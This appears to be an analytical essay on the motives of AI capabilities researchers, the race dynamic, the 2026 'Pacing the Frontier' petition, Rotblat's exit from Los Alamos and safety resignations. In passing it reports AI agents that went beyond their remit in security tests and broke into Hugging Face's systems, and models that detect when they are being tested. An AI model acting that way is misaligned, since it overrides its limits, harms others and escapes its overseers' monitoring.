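The result depends on the numbers. If each developer thought that rushing alone carried a risk below 28% instead of 50%, each would rush whatever the other did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. If racing made both so careless that the risk rose above 70%, A should hold back even against a rival who rushed. More rivals also make restraint harder. If A had five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of holding back, there would be only a 33% chance that all five did. Carlsmith adds that a developer who doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless and not even want an agreement.

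### Opposite beliefs, same career

Some capabilities researchers on Gao's list are racing because they think international coordination is hopeless, and others because they think it is possible and a ban might come first. Since they reach the same conclusion from opposite beliefs, it is natural to suspect that they had already chosen it.

But neither belief alone justifies the career. People in the first group also have to believe that someone worse would soon build it if they didn't. People in the second have to believe that a ban would be a mistake, usually because they think the risk is small or, like Bostrom in his calculation, that delay would lead to more deaths. The two groups disagree about more than coordination, so both can be sincere and consistent.

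Gao's observation also doesn't show that beliefs about coordination have no influence. He said only that he knew both capabilities and safety researchers who held each belief. Suppose 80% of people who think coordination is hopeless worked on capabilities, compared with 20% of those who think it is possible. The belief would make a large difference, but Gao would still know people in all four groups.

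Rationalisation would be easier to spot by watching one person over time. A researcher who is racing because she thinks coordination is hopeless should want to slow down if she learns that coordination is possible. If she starts worrying about a ban instead, she was probably going to build superintelligence anyway. Her colleagues could notice this reaction, but it wouldn't appear in a list of types.

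The plan to finish before a ban also has a moral problem. If governments were about to forbid superintelligence because their citizens did not want it, a researcher who hurried to build it first would knowingly be imposing it on them. Häggström's objection about consent applies even more strongly to that researcher than to a company that merely fails to ask for consent.

Gao's acquaintances who fear an AI winter also need to believe that a long delay would be bad. Someone who thinks alignment is far from solved might welcome a winter, since it would give researchers years to work on safety without a race. But funding for safety research might also disappear. The fear also looks dated in late 2026, when Amodei and many of his employees worry that progress is too fast.

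Others on the list think superintelligence is inevitable and like being part of history. If it is inevitable, one more researcher won't be the reason it arrives, which weakens one objection to joining. But inevitability isn't a reason to join, because they could just as well do safety work or take a job in another field. The chance to take part attracts them, and that is a form of glory.

### Is it really coming anyway?

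Several rich companies are trying to build superintelligence now, so one person's refusal will not stop them. In the longer term, much depends on governments. Aguirre thinks superintelligence is far from inevitable and points out that people have already put limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. He thinks a cap on computing power is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

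Carlsmith agrees that the chip supply chain gives governments leverage, but he doubts they could keep up a ban for decades. Many countries might eventually be able to build dangerous AI, a new leader could withdraw from an agreement, and inspectors would find it hard to police research on algorithms. If he is right, someone may well build superintelligence eventually, but governments could still affect whether that happens in three years or in fifteen, and the extra time could matter a great deal to safety researchers.

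### One engineer and one company

A person is replaceable to the extent that someone else would do the same work if they didn't. Suppose an engineer would make a company's training runs 2% cheaper, and its next choice would make them 1.8% cheaper. By taking the job, she contributes only the extra 0.2 percentage points, although the other candidate may then join a rival and speed it up. If the company could find nobody else, she would contribute the full 2%.

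The same subtraction applies to any good she does. If she writes the same code as the other candidate would have, her concern about safety makes no difference to the model. It matters if, for example, she reports a failed safety test that he would have ignored. So an engineer who says she is replaceable has a good excuse for the harm, but she needs to explain what she would do differently from her replacement.

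In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith separates whether a company is good for the world from whether a particular person should work there. He joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, because frontier companies can do some useful things that others can't, and these seemed to outweigh its contribution to the race. He was less sure of this than he would have liked, but he didn't think his decision to work there depended on it. He also thought that safety researchers he knew were right to work at companies he considered more likely to be harmful.

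Carlsmith had just accepted the job, so this conclusion suited him. He was open about how the job might distort his judgement, including through the company's shares and the influence of like-minded colleagues. His distinction also justifies working there as a safety researcher much better than as a pretraining engineer. A safety researcher can do good inside a harmful company if her work makes its models less dangerous. A pretraining engineer helps the company build stronger models sooner, so if the company is harmful because of its part in the race, her work is likely to be harmful too.

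### New companies bring new rivals

Founding a company differs from filling a job because it adds a competitor that would not otherwise exist. Aguirre notes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the aim of developing AGI. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google and feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. Former OpenAI staff later started Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after leaving OpenAI. People who did not trust the existing developers kept creating new ones, which gave the existing developers more rivals to fear.

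This history counts heavily against premise 4 when a founder uses it. Hassabis himself blames chatbots for turning general models into a commercial contest, and ChatGPT made chatbots popular. Still, we can't know what would have happened without OpenAI, and Google might have raced anyway.

Aguirre also observes that everyone in the race believes they will be the best steward of the power AI brings. At most one of them can be right, so if they all believe it, any one person's belief is little evidence that it is true.

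Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the most developed defence of entering the race. He describes Anthropic's plan as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competition pushes its rivals to copy them. He says the plan was never to build safe AI faster than others could build unsafe AI. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

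Amodei admits to a "real tension" in this plan. A company that leads can influence the others more, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record has vindicated the strategy overall, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or some of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. Since Amodei concedes that the plan still works to some extent even when Anthropic isn't ahead, Mowshowitz sees less reason for it to lead.

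A careful company can also have accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of control during security tests and that one group had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. That they were less severe is some evidence for premise 3, but two companies and a few incidents are too few to show how much safer the careful one is.

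### What holding back could achieve

Carlsmith describes two ways a developer can slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", which means using its head start to work on safety. A company nine months ahead of its rivals could use up to nine months this way before they caught up. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Its rivals would still be dangerous, but they might feel less pressure to hurry, and the company could put more of its people on safety research that everyone can use.

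Neither does much when rivals are close behind and determined to continue, so Carlsmith puts more hope in restraint that binds several developers at once. He is fairly pessimistic about governments slowing the companies within their own borders, and more pessimistic about agreement between countries.

Carlsmith also estimates how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. Suppose safe superintelligence would end both. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give future generations. He thinks safety researchers could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps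 not for decades.

He thinks the harms of restraint could sometimes outweigh the gain in safety, even if a significant risk of misalignment remained. An international system strong enough to stop AI projects could concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it, and democracies that slowed down alone might lose ground to authoritarian governments.

The authoritarian rival American companies usually have in mind is China. In November Amodei still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and called a pause infeasible and undesirable. But according to Mowshowitz, he also argued that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. If so, fear of China might still justify staying ahead, but it would not justify American companies racing one another as fast as they can.

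### "Pacing the Frontier"

The petition of 28 July 2026, reprinted by thezvi, is the best public evidence of what people inside the AI race think about slowing it down. The signatories wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better but might not, and that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They saw a "real risk" that capabilities would then advance too fast for people to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

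They asked only that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say when to use those tools, how much to slow progress or who should decide.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of whom withheld their names, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). By early August, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, put the number at 1,324. Senior signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Fortune (2026) reported.

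The first-day signatories included 330 people from OpenAI and 533 from Anthropic, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's staff. The rest of Anthropic's staff may have disagreed, missed the petition or preferred not to sign anything. Only a tiny share of Google's far larger workforce signed.

In many of the 70 public comments that akrolsmir saved that day, the writers describe a race they feel unable to leave. Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, thought that competition made companies do only minimal work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders consider the chance of disaster uncomfortably high.

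A few were blunter about their own role. Swante Scholz worried that Google, his employer, was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, said the industry is trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Other signatories were much less worried or much less keen to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well prepared. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its advantage and not slow down while competitors advanced.

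The comments are better evidence of the pressure on companies than of why the commenters took their jobs. The commenters could easily explain the race without mentioning their salary or how much they enjoy the work. The race argument may be their motive, or it may be the explanation they find easiest to give in public.

Some signatories saw the petition as a way to change what people expect of one another, which is what matters in a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped it would create "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and different companies can see that the others also want to slow down.

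### What followed

On 4 August, Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, backed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules. Two Anthropic employees then resigned within about two weeks. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Jon Benton warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", and Coxon's later warning drew far more attention.

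On 12 September Amodei went further than the petition, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. In 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on the speed of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

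Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Altman quickly promised to do the same, while Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. This looks like an example of the Race to the Top, though admitting evaluators need not slow a company down much. Limits on speed would be a bigger sacrifice, and it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let competitors agree on them. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support.

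That support did not come. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of controls and audits, which are voluntary and do not limit how fast companies may improve their models. Trump said at the event that there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

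By November Amodei was proposing legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. He also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a form of coordination between the two governments that many builders consider the least likely to cooperate, though it does not slow anyone down.

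The claim that no one would slow down could mean that no developer would slow down alone, or that none would slow down even if the others did. The petition supports the first reading, since its signatories complained of this pressure and mostly stayed in their jobs. It is evidence against the second, at least for the people who signed, because they would have little reason to ask for a way to slow everyone down if they wanted to race regardless. Their willingness to slow down is mostly untested, because nobody has yet offered them an agreement that would require their company to give up its lead.

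If the first claim is true and the second is false, a builder who relies on the race argument has a strong reason to support limits that bind every company. An executive who says rivals leave no choice, then lobbies against a workable limit on those rivals, is helping to preserve the situation they use as an excuse.

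## Do the reasons reduce to status and power?

The reader who answered Gao's list with "status + power" meant that these two motives explain most of it. Some entries clearly fit. A researcher who expects a big breakthrough to bring glory wants status, and so, largely, does one who likes telling people about a product that millions use. Wanting to build superintelligence before someone worse does can easily be described as wanting power, even if the purpose is to protect everyone. But others on the list mention neither status nor power. They fear an AI winter, find the problems fun, have an idea they have always wanted to try, or think alignment is a capabilities problem. Anyone who attributes their work to status or power has to suppose that they are wrong about their own motives.

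### Sincere and mistaken

They could be wrong without lying. Suppose OpenAI offers an engineer a job. The salary, the famous colleagues and the chance to take part in something historic make her want to accept before she has considered whether she should. Then she reads that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, finds this convincing, and stops reading. She believes what she tells her friends about her decision, but she checked the argument less carefully than she would have if it had been a reason to turn the job down.

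The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves partly because someone who believes a flattering story tells it more convincingly. Competition between companies could also favor sincere believers, even if nobody deceived themselves. A founder who believes that only his company can be trusted with AGI will probably recruit better than one who is pretending, so successful founders will tend to be sincere, whether or not they are right.

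This is the strongest version of the reductive claim, because it accepts that builders mean what they say. It also fits what Duvenaud told Gates, that our motivations are not very clear to us and that status was probably his main one. But it makes builders' statements nearly useless as evidence. An engineer who joined to keep AGI out of worse hands and an engineer who only thinks she did will sincerely give the same answer in an interview, so we have to look at what they do to tell them apart.

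### Meaning and results

One participant in the discussion of Gao's list thought that meaning, or self-actualisation, was a better model than status, and gave the example of the tragic hero who dies trying to build AGI safely. The example separates the two motives because, if AGI kills everyone, nobody will be left to admire the hero. A person who finds comfort in that role must want to be able to respect their own life, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

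The other explanation was an interest in real-world results. One way to distinguish this from a wish for status is to consider how a researcher would react if another laboratory found a cure for Alzheimer's disease first. A researcher who simply wants a cure to exist should be delighted, while one who wants to have found it will be disappointed. Merton's history of priority disputes suggests that scientists are often disappointed, though some of that disappointment may come from losing an interesting problem rather than losing credit.

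### What each account predicts

The explanations differ most when circumstances change. The table shows how a capabilities researcher would probably behave if each explanation were true, including the explanation that the stated reason is the real one.

| What changes | Status and power | Meaning | Interest in results | The stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will learn who did the work | Loses interest, unless the work brings power | Carries on if it still feels important | Carries on | Carries on |
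| The stated reason lapses | Stays and finds another reason | Stays if the work still feels historic | Stays while results keep coming | Leaves |
| Leaving would cost money and position | Stays, unless leaving brings more respect | Leaves if staying feels shameful | Stays if no one else has the equipment | Leaves if the reason no longer holds and the cost is bearable |
| An equally prestigious safety job comes up | Has no strong preference | Takes the job that seems more heroic | Stays, unless safety work gives results as solid | Moves if safety work would serve the reason better |

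Gao's unpublished hobby projects are evidence for the first row and against status as his only motive. The safety job would be a good test if a company offered its pretraining staff a transfer to safety work at the same pay and rank and published how many accepted. No company seems to have done this.

Even that test would not be perfect. A capabilities researcher can prove an achievement by running the model on a benchmark, but nobody knows for certain which alignment research will matter for superintelligence. Someone who wants recognition might therefore prefer capabilities work, but someone who enjoys quick feedback would prefer it too.

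### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The best-known case of a stated reason ceasing to apply comes from the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with James Chadwick's British team.

Rotblat recalled that he "gradually" worked out a rationale for working on the bomb (quoted in Miller 2005). He convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that they would use it, even against Germany. This resembles the self-deception theory's account of how people come to such work, although the fear of a German bomb was reasonable.

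Rotblat soon had doubts. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this was a betrayal of an ally, as thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the nuclear arms race that Bohr expected between East and West.

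Rotblat could also see that even the Americans, with all their resources, were a long way from finishing a bomb. In a 1998 interview he said he had realised almost on arrival that his fear of a German bomb was groundless, but had kept working, unhappily, in case the Germans found a shortcut. In late 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to an intelligence report, the Germans weren't working on a bomb. A few days later Rotblat said he wanted to leave.

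Chadwick reported back that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to return to England, join a flight to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could easily show that agents had invented the conversations they reported. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve, and a box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to the ship.

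According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an accusation of spying kept Joseph Rotblat out of the United States until 1964. He moved into medical physics, where he was sure nuclear science would do good, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries work against nuclear weapons. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb.

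Rotblat eventually gained great status from leaving, including half of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. But he could hardly have foreseen a prize that came 51 years later. He had also agreed to hide his reason for leaving, which would have earned him respect, and he first explained it publicly in 1985. His departure is evidence for two rows of the table, because his stated reason for working on the bomb had lapsed and almost nobody knew why he was leaving.

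Rotblat wondered why others who had joined because of Germany did not leave as well. The most common reason he heard was curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether the theory was right and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared taking a stand alone would harm their careers. He thought these three groups together were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

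Only the fear for careers is plainly about status or money. Rotblat learned these reasons from conversations, and people admit to curiosity more readily than to ambition, so he may have underestimated careerism. The scientists who switched their justification from Germany to Japan are harder to interpret. We would expect people who wanted to stay anyway to find a new reason just as the old one expired, but the war with Japan was still killing people, so the new reason was a serious one. To judge their sincerity, we would need to know whether they would have joined the project if Japan had been the only enemy.

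Rotblat's own case is also less simple than it sounds. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) warned readers that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" and that this did not mean they were unimportant. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to become a British or American citizen, and Groves worried about foreigners taking the bomb's secrets home. In December 1944 the American and British governments quarrelled because French scientists on the project wanted to visit Paris, where their former boss was a known Communist. Brown argues that it suited Chadwick to remove everyone who wasn't British from his team. Brown adds that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics for several years to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

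Stan Norris, who has written about Groves, noted in a comment on Wellerstein's post that eight months passed between Groves's remark and Rotblat's departure. Rotblat said he left because the German threat had ended, not because of the remark, and the delay fits that explanation quite well. Brown's findings are a more serious problem, because if Chadwick wanted Rotblat gone, Rotblat had less resistance to overcome, and we cannot be sure that he would have left if his superiors had pressed him to stay.

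### Resignations from AI companies

Several people have left AI companies over safety since Hinton left Google in 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) compares their resignations in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same month amid disputes over how much OpenAI prioritized safety. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

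These people gave up different things. Leike soon joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company to build safe superintelligence, so both stayed at the frontier and their departures fit every column of the table. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Sharma left to pursue poetry, which is harder to explain as a bid for power. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and later wrote that "we may not survive" the race to build machines much smarter than people.

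Coxon's resignation that September is the most informative case because we know the most about what he gave up. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that staff must stay for six before any of their shares vest. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the company went public. Axios points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and had presumably collected their shares. Coxon knowingly gave up a large and nearly certain reward, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

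He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about what would happen next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Models had also become harder to monitor, partly because they could now detect when people were testing them. According to Reporter.gr, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. By September he had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

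His earlier career is harder to reconcile with concern about safety. He had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, so he knew of the danger long before he joined OpenAI in 2023. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he saw AI as the most exciting opportunity on the planet. A friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He says he assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary. If this assumption let him keep working, he resembles Rotblat, who also left when a belief that had justified the work stopped being credible. It may also have been a convenient belief while the work was exciting and the danger seemed far away.

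In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) contrasts Coxon with Hubinger, who agreed with him about the danger but stayed. She thinks they differ over whether fear of a less careful competitor is a good enough reason to keep working. But Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger leads alignment research, so the same concern could lead Coxon to quit and Hubinger to stay.

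Leaving also brought Coxon status. More than 100 million people saw his post within days. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he had a Wikipedia article by the next day, was soon giving interviews to Wired and Time, and would have more job options than the week before. He had told the Wall Street Journal before he posted, so he evidently wanted people to notice.

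However, we should judge Coxon's motive by what he could expect beforehand. According to Lichtenberg, Leike's post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million. Both men were better known in the field than Coxon, who says the response surprised him. For an unknown researcher who wanted fame, giving up Anthropic shares for the chance of an unusually popular post would have been a poor bet. Coxon also needed attention to persuade governments to act, so wanting it does not show that he wanted it for himself.

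On 9 November, at Stanford University, he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he was keeping them, explaining, "I like money, bro." After people on social media ridiculed him, he promised to give the shares' whole value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. He hasn't named the recipients. The promise followed the ridicule within days, so concern for his reputation explains it better than it explains his resignation. He may have given up one fortune mainly on principle and promised this one partly out of embarrassment.

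Public resignations are a biased sample. We know about Coxon and Leike because they announced their reasons to a large audience. A researcher who quietly moves to a hospital or a university for the same reasons gains no status and never appears in an article like Lichtenberg's. We also don't hear from people who turned down jobs at frontier companies. The cases we can study therefore overrepresent people who wanted an audience, and probably make leaving look more like a way to gain status than it usually is.

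### When every motive counts as status

Someone determined to defend the reductive claim could still explain all of this. Perhaps Rotblat wanted to be the kind of person he could admire, Coxon wanted the respect of people who worry about AI, and Gao wanted to feel skilled even when nobody was looking. One participant in another online argument about AI went further, saying that people deceive themselves largely to keep a coherent story about who they are. On that view, people may give up a lot to maintain the story, and even their sacrifices can be self-serving.

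If "status" covers any wish to matter, including in one's own eyes, no evidence could disprove the claim that researchers act for status. The claim would explain a researcher's decision to stay or to leave equally well. It would no longer predict who will stay, which was the reason for wanting an explanation. Explanations based on meaning have the same weakness, since almost anything a person chooses can be called meaningful to them.

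If status means the respect that other people give by choice, the claim that everyone's motives reduce to it can be tested, and it is false. Gao programmed for fun without an audience, and Rotblat agreed to conceal his reason for leaving. Research on status does make it likely that status is one motive for most capabilities researchers, and it is plausibly the main motive for some, as Duvenaud guesses it is for him. But someone can be motivated partly by status without their other motives reducing to it. For example, a researcher who enjoys both the respect and the work might leave if either disappeared.

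### Motives and arguments

Even if every builder wanted only status, their arguments could still be right. An engineer's reasons for taking a job in San Francisco don't affect whether a Chinese company can train a dangerous model by 2028. If she took the job for the money, that would explain why she might accept a bad argument, but a critic would still have to show that the argument is bad.

Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. An outsider cannot inspect Anthropic's unreleased models, so if an employee says they are safe, it matters that the employee owns shares in the company. Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is above 10% also rests mostly on his judgement, because nobody can check it against a record of past extinctions. In these cases, a suspicious motive is a reason to give the statement less weight and look for evidence from people with different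 interests.

Motives also matter when a builder's argument is about the builder. A founder who says that AGI will be safer in his hands is partly making a claim about what he wants. If he wants power for its own sake, that claim is probably false. So it was relevant for Sutskever and Brockman to ask in 2017 what Altman was really after, and for Musk's legal team to read out Brockman's diary. An engineer who argues that someone else would write the same code isn't making a claim about her own character, so her motives are mostly irrelevant.

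### The same charge against safety advocates

People who warn about AI have incentives too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or deliberate "fear marketing" for Anthropic, which was weeks from selling shares. A company might gain if investors concluded that its product was powerful enough to end the world. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. According to Hindustan Times, some critics instead saw his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulations that would favour the largest companies, promoted by people in the effective altruism movement. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety.

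The charge also applies to people outside the companies. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that does capabilities work, have criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book. When one reader accused the founders of believing what was profitable for them, another replied that the same accusation could be made against Yudkowsky and Soares. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where they work, had paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and it might lose its donations if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low.

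The financial incentives are stronger for people who build AI than for those who warn about it. Yudkowsky is paid $600,000, less than half of the $1.5 million that the average OpenAI employee received in shares alone in 2025, and Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft. The founders of Mechanize could become billionaires if it succeeds. But $600,000 is a lot for nonprofit work, and safety advocates could also lose standing by changing their minds. A leading critic of AI companies who decided that the danger was small would disappoint most of his admirers.

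Both sides answered by pointing to their past. One of the Mechanize founders said he had been arguing against AI risk in hundreds of posts since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He thought friends and colleagues influence people's opinions far more than money does. Yudkowsky said he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who was paying for rapid progress in AI, that alignment might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that alignment research would not be finished in time and that MIRI would mostly warn the public. He had also received a gift of cryptocurrency, given partly so that he would be free to change his mind.

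These replies are good answers to the charge that money created the opinions, but weaker answers to the charge that money and admiration help keep them in place. Yudkowsky did risk his funding in 2001, but both times he changed his mind he became more worried about AI, and the harder change for a safety advocate is to become less worried. Likewise, the founder's old posts cannot show how he would respond today to strong evidence that his company's work was dangerous.

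Safety researchers may also be tempted to do work that merely looks important, because it can earn them respect when it is hard to tell which alignment research will help. They may also do capabilities work while telling themselves and others that it is alignment, and the line between the two is blurry enough that they might not notice.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction belong to science fiction, wrote in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that some companies use warnings about AI to push governments into burdening their competitors, and that some entrepreneurs use them to interest investors. He had also seen people start with mild statements, get attention and praise, and become more alarmist. Once they had taken a public position, they felt obliged to stay consistent with it.

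Ng then cautioned against applying this to individuals, writing that the motivations behind "any specific person's actions are hard to guess". He said he therefore usually argues about what a policy would do, such as whether it would harm open-source AI, and not about why someone supports it. He recommended that people be open about their own motives and described himself as strongly in favour of open source. Most of his letter is still about other people's motives, and its opening assumes that the dangers are exaggerated. The incentives he lists and the rewards for building AI could both exist whether AI is perfectly safe or about to kill everyone.

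## What is meant by calling alignment a capabilities problem

Gao's list of reasons people do capabilities work includes a belief about the technology itself, that alignment is a capabilities problem. If this belief is right, a pretraining engineer's fear of AI doesn't conflict with the job, because the work that makes models stronger also makes them safer.

People who say this can mean at least five different things:

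1. Doing what its developers intend is one of the things a capable system can do.
2. Smarter models understand instructions and human values better, so they misbehave less.
3. Only frontier models have the problems that alignment researchers need to study.
4. Researchers will need very capable AI to help them solve alignment.
5. Customers want obedient systems, so companies will solve alignment in order to sell them.

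A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. They also lead to different conclusions about what people should do. If researchers need to study frontier models, somebody has to build them, but if customers will force companies to solve alignment, hardly anyone needs to work on it for the sake of safety.

### Obedience as an ability

In an online discussion of how alignment differs from capabilities, one participant pointed out that programmers intend their systems to be capable. The developers of a chess program want it to win, so a version that wins more often does more of what they intend. If alignment means doing what developers intend, even faster chips improve it. The participant noted that GPT-4 gave users more of what they wanted than GPT-3 had, mainly because OpenAI used more computing power.

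An alignment researcher replied that alignment is about what a system is trying to do. By that definition, a chess program that tries to win is aligned with its developers even if it plays badly and loses, while a strong program that loses on purpose isn't. The researcher added that even if "capabilities" meant everything that makes AI more useful, alignment would be a very small part of it. Much of the rest would be better chips, programming tools and training algorithms, which don't affect what a system is trying to do.

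In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes "goal alignment" from "value alignment". Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. Goal alignment is close to an ordinary ability, and Pachocki says work on it has been extremely useful in practice. But when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment, he usually means value alignment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems show why the difference matters. According to Pachocki, they followed a rule against manipulating people, but in other ways went beyond what they were supposed to do and violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

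### Understanding what people want

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a version of the claim that smarter models should be easier to align. Language models learn a lot about human values in pretraining, and Anthropic thought this was much like learning about any other subject, so larger models should have a more accurate picture of what people value. Suppose a manager asks an AI system to "make the complaints stop". A weak model might delete the complaints, whereas a stronger one would infer that the manager wants it to fix whatever customers are complaining about.

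This removes misunderstanding as one cause of bad behaviour, but a model could still understand what people want and do something else. The alignment researcher in the online discussion compared such a model to a high-functioning sociopath, who can plan, invent and do science without compassion. Understanding what people want can also help a model deceive them, as it helps a con artist.

Anthropic wanted to train models both to understand human values and to act on them, and did not say that understanding alone was enough. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is also cautious about assuming that current training methods produce "alignment by default." Finding out whether stronger models behave better requires measurement.

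### Problems that only frontier models have

Anthropic said the need to study frontier models was a major reason it existed. It argued that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers need to know how their methods change as models grow. Some methods don't work at all on small models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which answer is right. If the models are too weak to argue coherently, researchers learn almost nothing about whether debate would work with stronger ones.

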